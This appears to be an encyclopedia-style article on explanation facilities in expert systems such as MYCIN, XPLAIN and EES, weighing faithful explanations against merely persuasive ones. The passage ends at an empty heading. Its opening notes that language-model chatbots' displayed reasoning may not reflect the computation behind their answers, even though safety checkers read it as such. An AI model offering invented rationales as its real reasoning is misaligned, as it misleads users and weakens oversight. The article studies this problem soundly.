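# Explanation facilities in expert systems and other software: satisfying the user or revealing the process

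## What an explanation facility is and what it can be about

An explanation facility is the part of a computer program that answers a user's questions about its advice or its steps. Programmers began to build such facilities in the early 1970s, at first for medical programs used by doctors. Explanations later appeared in tutoring software, computer algebra packages and online recommendation services. In some of these programs, the explanation came directly from the steps the program had carried out. In others, the designers supplied a separate text because the real steps would not have helped the user or persuaded anyone.

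Many chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, show some reasoning along with the answer, but that reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. This has revived the question of whether users should get an explanation that satisfies them or one that reveals the process. Users, and the people who check models for dangerous behaviour, still read the displayed reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. The term *reasoning display* covers whatever such a product shows as its reasoning: words the model generated before its answer, a summary of those words, or an explanation generated afterwards.

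### Programs that give expert advice

Most of the early history concerns expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field at the level of a human specialist. Researchers at Stanford University built one such program, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and the drugs for them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on MYCIN, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, mostly of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine, or interpreter, applies the rules to the facts of a case. One rule's conclusion can be a condition of the next, so given the fact A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", the interpreter concludes C.

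The same chapter includes understandability in its definition of an expert system, alongside expert performance and room for new knowledge. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, gave as the reason that users cannot know the whole program, yet they will act on its advice and are often responsible for the result. Buchanan granted that statistical programs also perform well, but said that restating the algebra of Bayes' theorem (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) tells their users very little.

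### A refused loan

Take an invented program at a bank, with these two rules among others:

- Rule 1: IF the applicant has held the current job for less than a year, THEN the applicant's income is unstable.
- Rule 2: IF the applicant's income is unstable AND the loan exceeds half a year's pay, THEN refuse the loan.

An applicant eight months into a job that pays 40,000 a year asks for a loan of 30,000. A program prints a refusal, a loan officer signs it, and the applicant wants to know why.

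The program could list its steps: eight months is less than a year, so the income counts as unstable; 30,000 is more than half a year's pay; therefore the loan is refused. It could instead print the reason for Rule 1, perhaps that local firms dismiss their newest staff first, so people in new jobs miss more repayments. Neither rule contains this reasoning, though the banker who wrote Rule 1 may have had it in mind. Or the program could print something soothing, such as that an adviser has looked at the case with great care.

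Each of these calls for different evidence. A programmer can compare the list of steps with the *execution trace*, the program's record of the steps it actually carried out. The claim about new jobs has to be tested against repayment data. The soothing sentence is meant to content the applicant, and the way to find out whether it did is to ask them.

Suppose the bank's data show that people in new jobs repay as reliably as everyone else. The list of steps is still accurate, but Rule 1 is a bad rule because its grounds are false. A loan officer would need the accurate list to notice this. Now suppose instead that people in new jobs do miss more repayments, but the program refused this applicant under a different rule, about postcodes, and the bank prints the text about new jobs because it sounds better. The bank has given a sound reason for a refusal, but not the reason for this one. An applicant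 who believes it, waits four months and applies again will be refused again. An explanation can also satisfy an applicant without giving either the true steps or good grounds. The sentence about the careful adviser may do so although no adviser exists, while an applicant who sees the true steps and good grounds for them may still be furious.

A *justification* is an account of why an answer or step is reasonable, whether or not the program used that account. Swartout's 1981 paper *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* distinguished justifying a program's actions from describing them. The programmer needs the justification while writing the program, but the finished program runs without it, just as a cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

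Users ask about both the steps a program took and the reasons for its advice. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, and he answered their spoken questions in person. One question, about the program's steps, was how it had calculated a target that looked rather low. Another was why it recommended a temporary cut in the dose. The reason was that the patient faced surgery, which can make a patient more sensitive to the drug, and a list of the program's operations would not have included that. The trials were informal and were not formally analyzed, so they show that users ask both kinds of question but not how often.

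### Steps, strategy and subject matter

Users can ask about more than the rules. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, a survey of the field, illustrates three kinds of explanation with a car-repair program that traces a dead engine to a clogged fuel filter. A trace explanation cites the rule that spluttering points to the filter, along with the fact that the engine spluttered. A strategic explanation gives the reason for the order of work, which is that the engine has three subsystems to check and the symptoms made the fuel system the most likely source of the fault. A deep explanation describes the mechanism by which a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

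The deep explanation would be true of the car even if no program had examined it, but whether the strategic explanation is true depends on how the program works. If the programmer had put the fuel system first on the list, and the program checked it first whatever the symptoms, the strategic explanation would be false even if it sounded sensible.

Southwick also sets aside explanation in the scientist's sense, such as explaining that a dog is soaking wet because it is raining. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls this "world explanation" and calls an account of the steps behind a piece of problem solving "decision explanation". The two are easy to confuse. If a doctor asks why a patient has a fever and the program displays "meningitis", the doctor has an explanation of the fever but not of how the program reached that diagnosis.

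Users may also want to know why the program did *not* reach some conclusion, or what it would have concluded from different data. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, count both among the questions an explanation tool should handle. The second question is useful for testing an explanation, because anyone with access to a rule-based program can answer it by changing a fact and running the program again. In the loan case, a rerun with fourteen months in the job would still end in a refusal, which would show that the bank's story about new jobs was wrong.

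### The line of reasoning and the line of explanation

A program's *line of reasoning* is the series of steps it took to reach its answer, and the *line of explanation* is the series of steps presented to the user as leading to that answer. Wick uses both terms, which also appear in the title of a 1988 workshop paper by Paris, Wick and Thompson. *Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Researchers who study language models call this "faithfulness".

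Explanations can be more or less faithful, and a short one can still be quite faithful. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* gives an example in which seven links lead from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. For a user with little expertise, their experimental program displays only two: the overactive gland raises the calcium in the blood, and the raised calcium causes the stones. This leaves out the hormone chemistry, but the full chain supports both statements. Omitting the postcode from an account of the loan refusal would do more damage, because it was the one fact that mattered.

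An explanation can be inaccurate without anyone intending it. The simplest way to make a program explain itself is to store a sentence beside each part of the code and print it on request. Swartout pointed out that a programmer can then change either the code or the sentence without updating the other. If the bank raises the threshold in Rule 1 from one year to two and forgets to edit the message, every applicant with eighteen months in a job gets a false explanation.

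### How explanation became a goal

The demand that medical programs explain themselves came out of a disappointment. Anthony Gorry at MIT had built a program that chose tests and treatments for sudden kidney failure by calculating probabilities and weighing the drawbacks and benefits of each option. Gorry (1972) reported in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* that it matched the decisions of expert kidney specialists in over 90 percent of the cases tested. In a sample session with an earlier application, for congenital heart disease, the user asks for the three most likely diseases, gets back code numbers with probabilities, and then has to ask for the name of disease 24, but never asks for a reason.

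Gorry thought the program's plain search looked better in the tests than it would on a real ward, because the list of diseases was short and their definitions were rigid. In one case the program correctly diagnosed a kidney inflammation and recommended the same treatment as the doctors, but the patient also had dangerously high blood pressure, which only the doctors recommended treating. This fault would have been easy to fix, but Gorry worried about how many more such fixes the program would need before it was of practical use.

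The repairs would have to come from experts, but several months of work with two kidney specialists had shown that they could state only part of what they knew in advance. Much of the rest came out only when they corrected a mistake in Gorry's own understanding or in the program. So an expert who is to improve a program has to be able to see where it goes wrong. Gorry wrote that if experts were to use and improve the program directly, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions", in terms that physicians could understand, with the steps of a deduction and the facts behind it laid out so that the expert could correct them. The explanation must show the steps the program actually took, because correcting any others would not improve it.

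Gorry published the argument in 1973, and it reached the MYCIN team when they were already working on explanation. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter of the MYCIN book, describes the program's first explanation feature as a debugging command that showed the programmer the current rule in program code. At their weekly meetings, the researchers agreed that doctors would also find the rule useful if it were in English. Gorry's paper gave them a broader reason to continue, and they extended his argument. He had written about experts who would repair the program, while the MYCIN team also had in mind ordinary doctors, who would consult the program and could refuse to use it but could not repair it.

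Once explanations were also meant for that second reader, acceptance became a primary concern. Scott, Clancey and colleagues open *Methods for Generating Explanations*, first published in 1977, with the claim that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. A later survey of 200 physicians seemed to support this. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that they ranked good explanations first among the requirements for an acceptable consulting program. The survey is evidence of what the physicians wanted, but it does not establish that explanations made them better at telling good advice from bad.

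### Five purposes, and which of them need fidelity

Looking back on the project, MYCIN's builders had five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists them as understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Understanding means knowing what is in the knowledge base and following the line of reasoning, which both the builder and the user need to do. Debugging, the original purpose, means finding the faulty rule. Education is on the list partly because users who learn something from a program are likely to use it again. Acceptance means convincing prospective users and their managers that the system's conclusions are reasonable, and persuasion means convincing a user that they are correct.

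Debugging requires fidelity, and so does understanding the program. Education does not always require it. A medical student who wants to learn why surgery calls for less digitalis needs a true justification, but it hardly matters whether the program used it.

An explanation can win acceptance or persuade without being faithful to the system's process at all. Both aims describe a state of the user, and the soothing sentence from the bank can produce that state as well as a true account can, or better. MYCIN's builders held instead that persuasion takes "the same kind of window into the knowledge base and line of reasoning" as the other purposes do. They reasoned that people who see how the system reaches its conclusions on a few test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be readier to trust it on new ones. Doctors also carry moral and legal responsibility for what they do with the advice.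 This is a good account of what *ought* to persuade a responsible doctor. But the step from test cases to new cases is safe only if the process shown is the one that will run on the new cases. A doctor shown an invented process has no way of telling, and will trust the system just as much.

Southwick warns that some explanations may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it, and proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables users to act on a conclusion or refute it. Lacave and Díez likewise begin by noting that, without explanations, users cannot reject a recommendation when it is wrong and hesitate to accept it even when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, while *acceptance* is only the willingness to agree, right or wrong. Yet Lacave and Díez's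 definition of explaining requires the result to be understandable to its receiver and satisfactory in meeting the receiver's expectations, and neither condition concerns what the program did.

Wallis and Shortliffe wanted explanations to reassure users and persuade them to accept unexpected advice, but they also required that explanations "adequately represent the reasoning processes of the program". The two aims rarely conflicted in MYCIN because its explanations were translations of the rules the program was using.

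## Explanations read from a record of the rules used: MYCIN

In 1973, MYCIN's explanation facility consisted of a single command, RULE, which printed the current rule in English. Two years later, doctors could follow the reasoning from any question up to the program's overall aim and back down to the laboratory results. Both versions depended on how MYCIN worked through its rules.

### Working back from a goal

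MYCIN starts with a goal and works back to the evidence, which programmers call backward chaining. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives the top rule, Rule 092. Roughly, if an organism needs treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To apply this rule, the program must establish whether any organism needs treatment. An organism needs treatment under Rule 090 if it is associated with significant disease. Under Rule 038, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. The program has no rule for working out where a sample came from, so it asks the doctor.

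Two procedures do this work by calling each other. The MONITOR checks a rule's conditions one by one. When a fact is missing, it calls FINDOUT, which looks up the rules that could supply the fact and passes them to the MONITOR. If the fact is something the doctor may already know, such as a laboratory result, FINDOUT asks the doctor first and tries the rules only if the doctor does not know.

MYCIN therefore normally asked a question to test a rule, and it tested the rule to reach a goal. It could explain the question by showing the rule and the goal.

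### Turning code into English

The rules were written in the programming language LISP, where a condition looks like (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG). The program translated this into "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg" by filling gaps in English fragments that the programmers had written for each function and each clinical fact. For example, the fragment for the place where an organism entered the body was "the portal of entry of *", and the program replaced the asterisk with "the organism". Scott and colleagues put the number of basic functions at 60, so once these had fragments, nobody had to write a description of each new rule.

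This removed much of the risk that Swartout saw in messages stored beside the code. If an expert lowered the strength of a rule from 0.8 to 0.6, the next printout would show 0.6, and the wording would change from "strongly suggestive evidence" to "suggestive evidence", without anyone editing a message. But people still wrote the fragments, and a mistake in one would have appeared in every rule that used it.

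### WHY, HOW and the history tree

The RULE command could not explain the program's reasoning beyond the current rule. Randall Davis replaced it with WHY and added a second command, HOW. This work was the start of TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts find and correct faults in MYCIN's knowledge, which is the use Gorry had in mind.

Both commands read the *history tree*, MYCIN's execution trace. Each node holds a goal and a record of how the program pursued it, either by asking the doctor or by trying rules. The node also shows whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. When checking a rule creates a new goal, that goal gets its own node below the one that contains the rule.

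Scott and colleagues print a session that has reached question 15, which asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The part of the tree that matters looks like this, slightly simplified:

- Goal: the identity of the organism (rules tried include Rule 003)
  - Goal: its gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups (the doctor's answer to question 11)
  - Goal: its category, meaning the family it belongs to (Rule 037)
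    - Goal: whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital (question 15)

The doctor replies to question 15 by typing WHY. The program moves from the hospital node to the node above it, where it finds the goal "category" and Rule 037. It prints both, separating the rule's conditions into those already met and those still open. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The program has yet to establish that the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital. If that is also true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also gives weak support (0.1) to another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which the program prints last because it does not bear on the current goal.

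MYCIN answers a second WHY from one node higher, where the goal is to identify the organism and the rule is Rule 003. The blood sample came from a sterile source, so under this rule, if the organism matches known members of its category in certain properties, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is one of them.

The HOW command goes down the tree instead. The program numbers the lines it prints, and the doctor types HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. The answer comes from the node for that goal, which the published fragment of the tree leaves out. Rule 027 had given 0.8 to "facultative" and 0.2 to "anaerobic" (living without oxygen). HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, leads to a node that contains no rules, only the doctor's earlier answer, so the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

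MYCIN's builders later took out the medical knowledge and kept the rest as EMYCIN, a tool for building expert systems in other fields. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the explanation features were included in EMYCIN and remained almost unchanged. This was possible because the explanation facility translates whatever rules the system contains.

### What the numbers mean

The numbers in the dialogue are *certainty factors*, which run from −1 to +1. At +1 the program treats a statement as definitely true, and at −1 as definitely false. At 0 it has no evidence, or the evidence for and against the statement balances. The expert who supplies a rule also gives it a certainty factor, which applies in full only when all the rule's conditions are certain. Otherwise the program multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of the weakest condition.

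In the hospital dialogue, the program listed "facultative" as established although its certainty was only 0.8. Rule 037 can then support its conclusion with a certainty of at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if every other condition is certain. The doctor sees the rule's strength, 0.8, and could easily mistake it for the strength of the conclusion about this patient. To find the lower figure, the doctor would have to type HOW 1.3 and do the multiplication.

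When two rules support the same conclusion, with strengths x and y, the program combines them as x + y(1 − x). The first rule leaves 1 − x of doubt, and the second removes a fraction y of that doubt. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

In another printed answer, the program is asked how it knows that an organism is *E. coli*. It lists the doctor's own answer, with a certainty of 0.3, and then three rules that raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The answer gives only these running totals, but a reader can use the formula to work out each rule's own contribution. The first rule must have added about 0.24, because 0.3 + 0.24 × 0.7 is roughly 0.47. By the same arithmetic, the second added about 0.15 and the third about 0.42, so the last rule contributed the most.

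A printout can accurately report a poor calculation. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, describes a fault in the program's first method of weighing evidence for and against a conclusion. The program added up each side separately and subtracted. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold for treating a conclusion as known. In about 1977 the builders changed the formula to divide the difference by one minus the smaller of the two strengths, which gives 0.99 in this case. An accurate display of the old calculation would at least have let an expert see that one rule was outweighing eight or nine others.

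The certainty factors also look more exact than they needed to be. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factors of all the rules to coarser scales. When they used steps of 0.2 from 0 to 1, the list of organisms changed in three cases, but the drugs changed in none. When they used only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. The treatment may have been so stable because one drug often works against many organisms. A doctor therefore had little reason to read much into the difference between 0.74 and 0.70. Shortliffe later moved away from the scheme. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that networks based on probability theory overcome many of its limitations.

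### Questions after the advice

The doctor could use WHY and HOW during the consultation. A separate question answerer, available both during and after the session, accepted questions typed in English, though its ability to interpret them was limited. It used a dictionary of about 1,400 words to reduce each word to a standard form, then compared the result with about 50 patterns to find the type of question. A small routine written for that type searched the history tree or the rules and filled in the blanks in a prepared answer.

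The record was enough to explain why the program had *not* reached a conclusion. When one user asks why it ruled out streptococcus, the routine first finds the rules that could have led to that conclusion, in this case only Rule 033, and then looks in the record for what stopped them. Rule 033 requires a round bacterium, and the program had already established that this one was rod-shaped, so it never tried the rule. If the question is mistaken, such as asking why the program rejected *E. coli* when it had concluded *E. coli*, the routine explains how the program reached that conclusion.

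### True to the rules, silent about their grounds

MYCIN's explanations were faithful, but only in a narrow sense. They showed the doctor the rules the program had applied or was trying to apply, and facts from its record, but not the reasons for believing those rules.

The doctor in the dialogue might wonder why it matters medically whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Rule 037 contains this condition but no reason for it. Typing WHY again only moves up to the next goal, and repeating the command leads eventually to the aim of choosing a treatment. The MYCIN group reviewed inadequate answers in seminars in 1979 and 1980, and found that a large share of them were inadequate because they didn't explain how a rule's conditions supported its conclusion. This gap was worst in teaching, where the user could not be expected to know the rules already. Clancey argued in *The Epistemology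 of a Rule-Based Expert System* for making such supporting knowledge explicit.

In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) acknowledged that a replay of the program's actions explains something only if the user already finds the program's basic approach intuitive. They thought users would, because the rules came from human experts and chaining "if–then" statements is a familiar way to reason. That assumption is plausible for an infection specialist, but less so for the non-specialists whom the program was meant to advise.

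Some of MYCIN's certainty factors reflected reasons that the printed rules did not state. One rule suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other organisms that can also infect burns. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that *Pseudomonas* gets extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who read the certainty factor as a likelihood would have misunderstood it, even though the program had printed the rule correctly.

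The facility also explained strategy poorly, because it could read the rules but not the code of the interpreter that chose among them. The programmers instead built their own knowledge of the interpreter into the routines that answered questions, and that knowledge could go out of date like any stored message.

Some of the program's behaviour had no medical rule behind it. Shortliffe found that physicians were annoyed when basic questions did not come first, so the program asked certain standard questions as soon as a new organism or culture came up. A rule might well use the answer later, but the program asked at that point to satisfy the physician. Some medical rules also contained decisions about when to ask a question. Rule 040 takes a certain skin lesion as evidence of *Pseudomonas*, but only if *Pseudomonas* is already suspected. The expert added that condition because he would not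 ask about the lesion otherwise, but in the English translation it looks like another piece of evidence.

The facility could misinterpret even the questions it was able to answer. The group found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had gone before. "Why?" after the hospital question might mean "what will you do with the answer?", "what has the hospital got to do with it?" or "haven't I told you already?" MYCIN always took the first meaning and printed its interpretation, so the doctor could see any misunderstanding. The question answerer also kept no record of the conversation, so the drug, the organism and the recommendation had to be spelled out each time, but doctors tended to type questions like "Why ampicillin?"

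### Rebuilding the drug selection so that it could be explained

The explanation facility's worst gap was that it could not properly explain MYCIN's choice of drugs, which was the choice a doctor was supposed to act on. The facility worked by retrieving rules, but rules only identified the likely organisms and screened out unsuitable drugs. Ordinary LISP code ranked the drugs and chose among them.

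Clancey describes in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* how this code had deteriorated. The best treatment for four organisms might be four different drugs, but a patient should usually get no more than two. The original program had no general way to reconcile these aims, so the team patched it for each special case until they were losing track of what any change would do. They also found it hard to keep useful records of the program's steps, and its logic was "too confusing to explain easily". They started over instead of keeping the code and writing a plausible account to go with it.

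The new algorithm has three stages. First, rules sort the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices. The program then proposes combinations from a fixed list of instructions. It tries one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then a first and a second choice, then a first and a third, and so on. Finally, it tests each proposal. The drugs must cover all the most likely organisms, no two may belong to the same class, and nothing about the patient, such as an allergy or a pregnancy, may rule them out. The program recommends the first proposal that passes.

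The program records the reasons for and against each drug at each stage, and a routine called CHRONICLER retrieves them. When a user asks why it recommended chloramphenicol for *E. coli*, the explanation is that the drug is a treatment of choice for *E. coli* in meningitis, the organism is sensitive to it, nothing ruled it out, and it belongs to the combination that covers all the organisms with the fewest drugs. When a user asks why it did not recommend penicillin for a staphylococcus, the explanation is that the organism was not definitely sensitive to penicillin.

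A doctor can also propose a different treatment. In one printed session, the doctor prefers ampicillin and gentamicin. Gentamicin is a third choice for one of the likely organisms, so the proposal counts as a first and a third choice. MYCIN's own recommendation is a first and a second choice, which comes earlier in the list used to produce the recommendation, and the program gives this as its reason. Clancey wanted such comparisons phrased as positively as possible, to avoid irritating the user.

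The order of the explanation differs slightly from the order of the reasoning. The program proposes a combination before testing it, but CHRONICLER lists the tests first because that is easier to follow. This reorders the reasons without inventing any, which matters little to a doctor deciding whether to accept the drug but might matter more to a programmer looking for a fault in the sequence.

Clancey reports that the new structure also significantly improved the program's performance, and that it made acceptable recommendations for a library of more than 100 meningitis patients. The problem was favourable, however, because the program had fewer than 50 drugs and fewer than 25 strategies to keep track of, and only had to explain why it did or did not prescribe a particular drug for a particular organism. Clancey hoped that the explanations would encourage thoughtful use, and expected users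 who were confused or disagreed with the criteria to feel free to reject the results.

The new algorithm kept some of the old weaknesses. Each medical principle had a sentence attached with blanks that the program could fill in, but the program could not analyse the principle itself. It could report that it had discounted a drug, but could not explain why some other principle had failed to apply. To supply the missing justifications, the team added notes with references and comments on the intent and shortcomings of the principles. The algorithm itself did not use these notes.

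## Explanations derived from a record of the program's design: XPLAIN and its successor

MYCIN's builders wrote notes giving the medical reasons for their drug-selection principles, but the program ran without the notes, so nothing ensured that the two matched. William Swartout, then at MIT, wanted to record such reasons as they shaped the program. He argued in *XPLAIN* (1983) that a trace of the finished program cannot supply them, because much of the programmer's reasoning has been "compiled out" of the code.

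His remedy, also called XPLAIN, was an automatic programmer that wrote the expert system and recorded how it arrived at each step.

### What the old program printed

Swartout's test case was the Digitalis Advisor, the program he had tried out on medical students in 1979. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is only slightly below a poisonous one. Too much can increase the heart's *automaticity*, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Several pacemakers working at once can cause ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the rhythm. High calcium or low potassium in the blood also increases automaticity, so a patient with either needs less digitalis.

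When the old advisor asked for the calcium level and the physician typed "why?", it printed three goals. The top goal was to begin therapy, one step in that was to check sensitivities, and the current step was to check the sensitivity due to calcium. This answer was accurate but contained nothing about the heart.

The trace of completed steps had too much detail. For a patient with myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, it showed the program adding myxedema to one list, removing it from a second, setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding myxedema to a third list. The lists were bookkeeping, and the 0.67 was the only hint that the program was going to cut the dose by a third.

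The programmers could have stored better sentences written in advance, which Swartout calls *canned text*. But someone might later change the code and forget to update the text, and the programmers would have had to foresee every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. The computer also has no model of what a stored sentence means, so it cannot easily draw an analogy or explain the same thing at a different level of detail.

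### How XPLAIN writes a program

XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* holds facts, for example that high calcium increases automaticity. Swartout compares these to what medical students learn in class during their first two years. The *domain principles* are methods, which students pick up later by watching experienced doctors. The automatic programmer, called the Writer, takes the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into more and more specific goals until it reaches operations the computer can carry out directly, such as multiplication.

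One of the subgoals is to anticipate toxicity. The principle for this has three parts, slightly simplified here:

- Goal: anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- Domain rationale: some finding causes a dangerous change, and an increased level of the drug causes the same change.
- Prototype method: if the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it.

The words "drug", "finding" and "dangerous change" are blanks. The Writer fills in digitalis as the drug and searches the domain model for findings that fit. High calcium and low potassium both fit because, like extra digitalis, they increase automaticity and can lead to ventricular fibrillation. The Writer then copies the method for each finding, producing one instruction about calcium and another about potassium, so nobody has to write a rule linking calcium to the digitalis dose.

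The two instructions do not specify what to do for a patient with both problems. The Writer plans to make both reductions, one after the other, but first it checks the domain model to see whether one finding caused the other, in which case two reductions would count a single problem twice. The effects must also be additive, or a second reduction would be pointless. Each reduction must multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative.

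In one printed run, the patient's calcium is 13, which is above the threshold of 11. The program therefore multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. If the patient's potassium had also been low and its constant had also been 0.8, the dose would have fallen to 0.16.

The Writer stores these decisions in a tree called the *refinement structure*, with "administer digitalis" at the top and the program's basic operations at the bottom. For each step, the tree records which principle produced it and which facts matched. The Writer does this once, before any consultation, and the finished program does not change from patient to patient.

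### Where the sentences come from

If a physician answers the question about potassium with "why?", XPLAIN builds its reply from the refinement structure. The first sentence states the goal above the current step, anticipating digitalis toxicity. The next two come from the domain rationale with its blanks filled in. They state that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that increased digitalis also increases automaticity. The last sentence comes from the method and states that the system reduces the dose if the potassium is low.

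The program asks about calcium next. If the physician types "why?" again, the reply is shorter because XPLAIN keeps track of what it has already explained. It adds only that calcium also increases automaticity and that the dose reduction works as it did for potassium.

A programmer could have stored the same sentences as canned text, and the physician would have seen no difference until medical knowledge changed. If someone corrected the domain model to show that calcium causes harm through a different mechanism, XPLAIN's explanation would describe that mechanism after the Writer was run again.

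XPLAIN can also leave bookkeeping steps out of its explanations to physicians. The developer marks a step in a method as of interest only to programmers, and every copy of the step inherits the mark. Physicians don't see the marked steps, but someone maintaining the program can display them.

### What the record guarantees

XPLAIN prints the justification from which the Writer derived the code, so the connection is closer than it would be for a plausible reason added afterwards. But the justification is not a record of the consultation. When the physician enters a potassium level, the program compares it with a threshold and multiplies. The Writer did the reasoning about pacemakers earlier, when it produced the code. The explanation therefore combines what the program is doing now with why the Writer made it that way. XPLAIN also let developers write parts of a program by hand, and for those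 parts it could only translate the code.

Building the design record exposed a medical error in the old advisor, although such a record can be accurate and still contain errors. The old advisor treated myxedema, like high calcium, as a condition that makes the patient more sensitive to digitalis, and its trace showed this accurately. When Swartout tried to derive that step from the new principle, myxedema did not fit, because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys and doesn't make the patient more sensitive to it, so it belonged in the part of the program that models excretion. Anyone could have read the 0.67 in the trace, but Swartout found the error only when he had to justify the step.

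The record also had gaps. The domain model contained a reason to lower the dose for high calcium but no reason to lower it by a fifth, because its causal links had no numbers and XPLAIN prompted the developer for any constants it required. XPLAIN also could not explain the Writer's checks, although Swartout conceded that whether two effects add up is a medical question physicians should be able to ask about. The new advisor still lacked the routines for judging whether the patient was improving and the model of how the body excretes the drug. Swartout's evidence that the explanations were better was a comparison of printed examples, which is persuasive for these questions but does not show how physicians would have used the answers.

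He also considered working backwards from a finished program to the reasons for it, which would have made it possible to explain programs not designed with explanation in mind. He expected this to require as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN did, and the result might be ambiguous, because more than one line of reasoning could lead to the same code.

Swartout did see a use for inaccurate explanations. An earlier version of the advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while the latest version used a sliding scale. A teacher might describe the threshold first because it is easier to grasp. Swartout suggested that XPLAIN could keep old versions of a program as a source of such "white lies", and then use a record of the changes to show the user how the program really worked. XPLAIN did not do this. He proposed the simplification as a step towards the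 accurate account, whereas the bank's soothing sentence would have replaced it.

### Explainable Expert Systems

At the University of Southern California, Swartout and his colleagues developed a successor called Explainable Expert Systems, or EES, a framework for building expert systems in any field. In 1985, Neches and colleagues argued in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* that the missing design knowledge made programs hard to maintain as well as to explain. To change a program, an EES developer would change the facts or principles and have the framework derive the program again.

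Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed nine requirements based on this work and on studies of how people explain things. The first is fidelity, which means that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. To ensure this, the facility must generate its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. This rules out text written in advance, because nobody can ensure that it will still match the program as the program changes.

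Most of the other requirements concern the conversation with the user. The text should read naturally and suit what the user already knows, and the facility should answer follow-up questions and offer another explanation when the first one fails. Moore and Paris also wanted developers to be able to extend the facility to new kinds of questions and reuse it in new fields.

They present fidelity as a condition of trust, but drift is a better argument for requiring it, since users cannot detect an unfaithful text. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris goes further and calls EES explanations "always guaranteed to be accurate" because they come from the underlying knowledge. This can only mean that the explanations agree with the knowledge base, which may be wrong.

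### Persuading a programmer to use SETF

EES was also designed to persuade. One of its prototypes, the Program Enhancement Advisor, suggested improvements to LISP programs. It might advise a user to replace the command SETQ with SETF. SETQ can store a value only in a simple variable, such as *x*, while SETF can also store one in other places, such as the first position in a list.

A conventional expert system would have needed only the rule "replace SETQ with SETF". EES derived the advice in several steps:

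1. The goal is to make the program easier to maintain.
2. To do that, apply replacements that improve maintainability.
3. Some of these are local, meaning that a single expression in the program is enough to show whether they apply. Others require looking in several places. Take the local ones first.
4. By definition, a replacement improves maintainability if the new command has a more general use than the old one.
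5. Replacing SETQ with SETF is one of the local replacements that meet this definition.

EES saved the steps in a *design history*, which corresponds to XPLAIN's refinement structure. When the user asks "why?" about the advice, a separate text planner tries to persuade the user to make the replacement. One of its strategies is to search the design history for goals that the replacement serves, keep those the user shares, and choose the most specific. In a sample dialogue, the user had asked at the start for a program that was easier to maintain, so the planner cites maintainability rather than the more general goal of improving the program.

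If the user asks "why?" again, MYCIN's method would move up to the next goal. EES takes the question to be about its last statement, in this case that replacing SETQ with SETF improves maintainability. It answers with the definition from step 4 and the difference between the two commands.

The planner could be persuasive and still faithful to the program's reasoning, because the design history limited it to reasons that had played a part in deriving the advice. From these, it chose the one most likely to matter to the user. The selection could still be one-sided. In Moore and Paris's example, the knowledge base contains many differences between SETQ and SETF, but the planner presents only the one that bears on maintainability. The strategy has no step that looks for reasons against the change.

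Paris acknowledges that some users may not agree that SETF makes a program easier to maintain, and considers it critical that these users can see the rationale. A programmer who learns that the advice depends entirely on SETF being more general can reject the advice if generality seems unimportant. If the explanation gave an invented reason instead, the programmer would be judging the advice on grounds it didn't depend on.

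### Few takers

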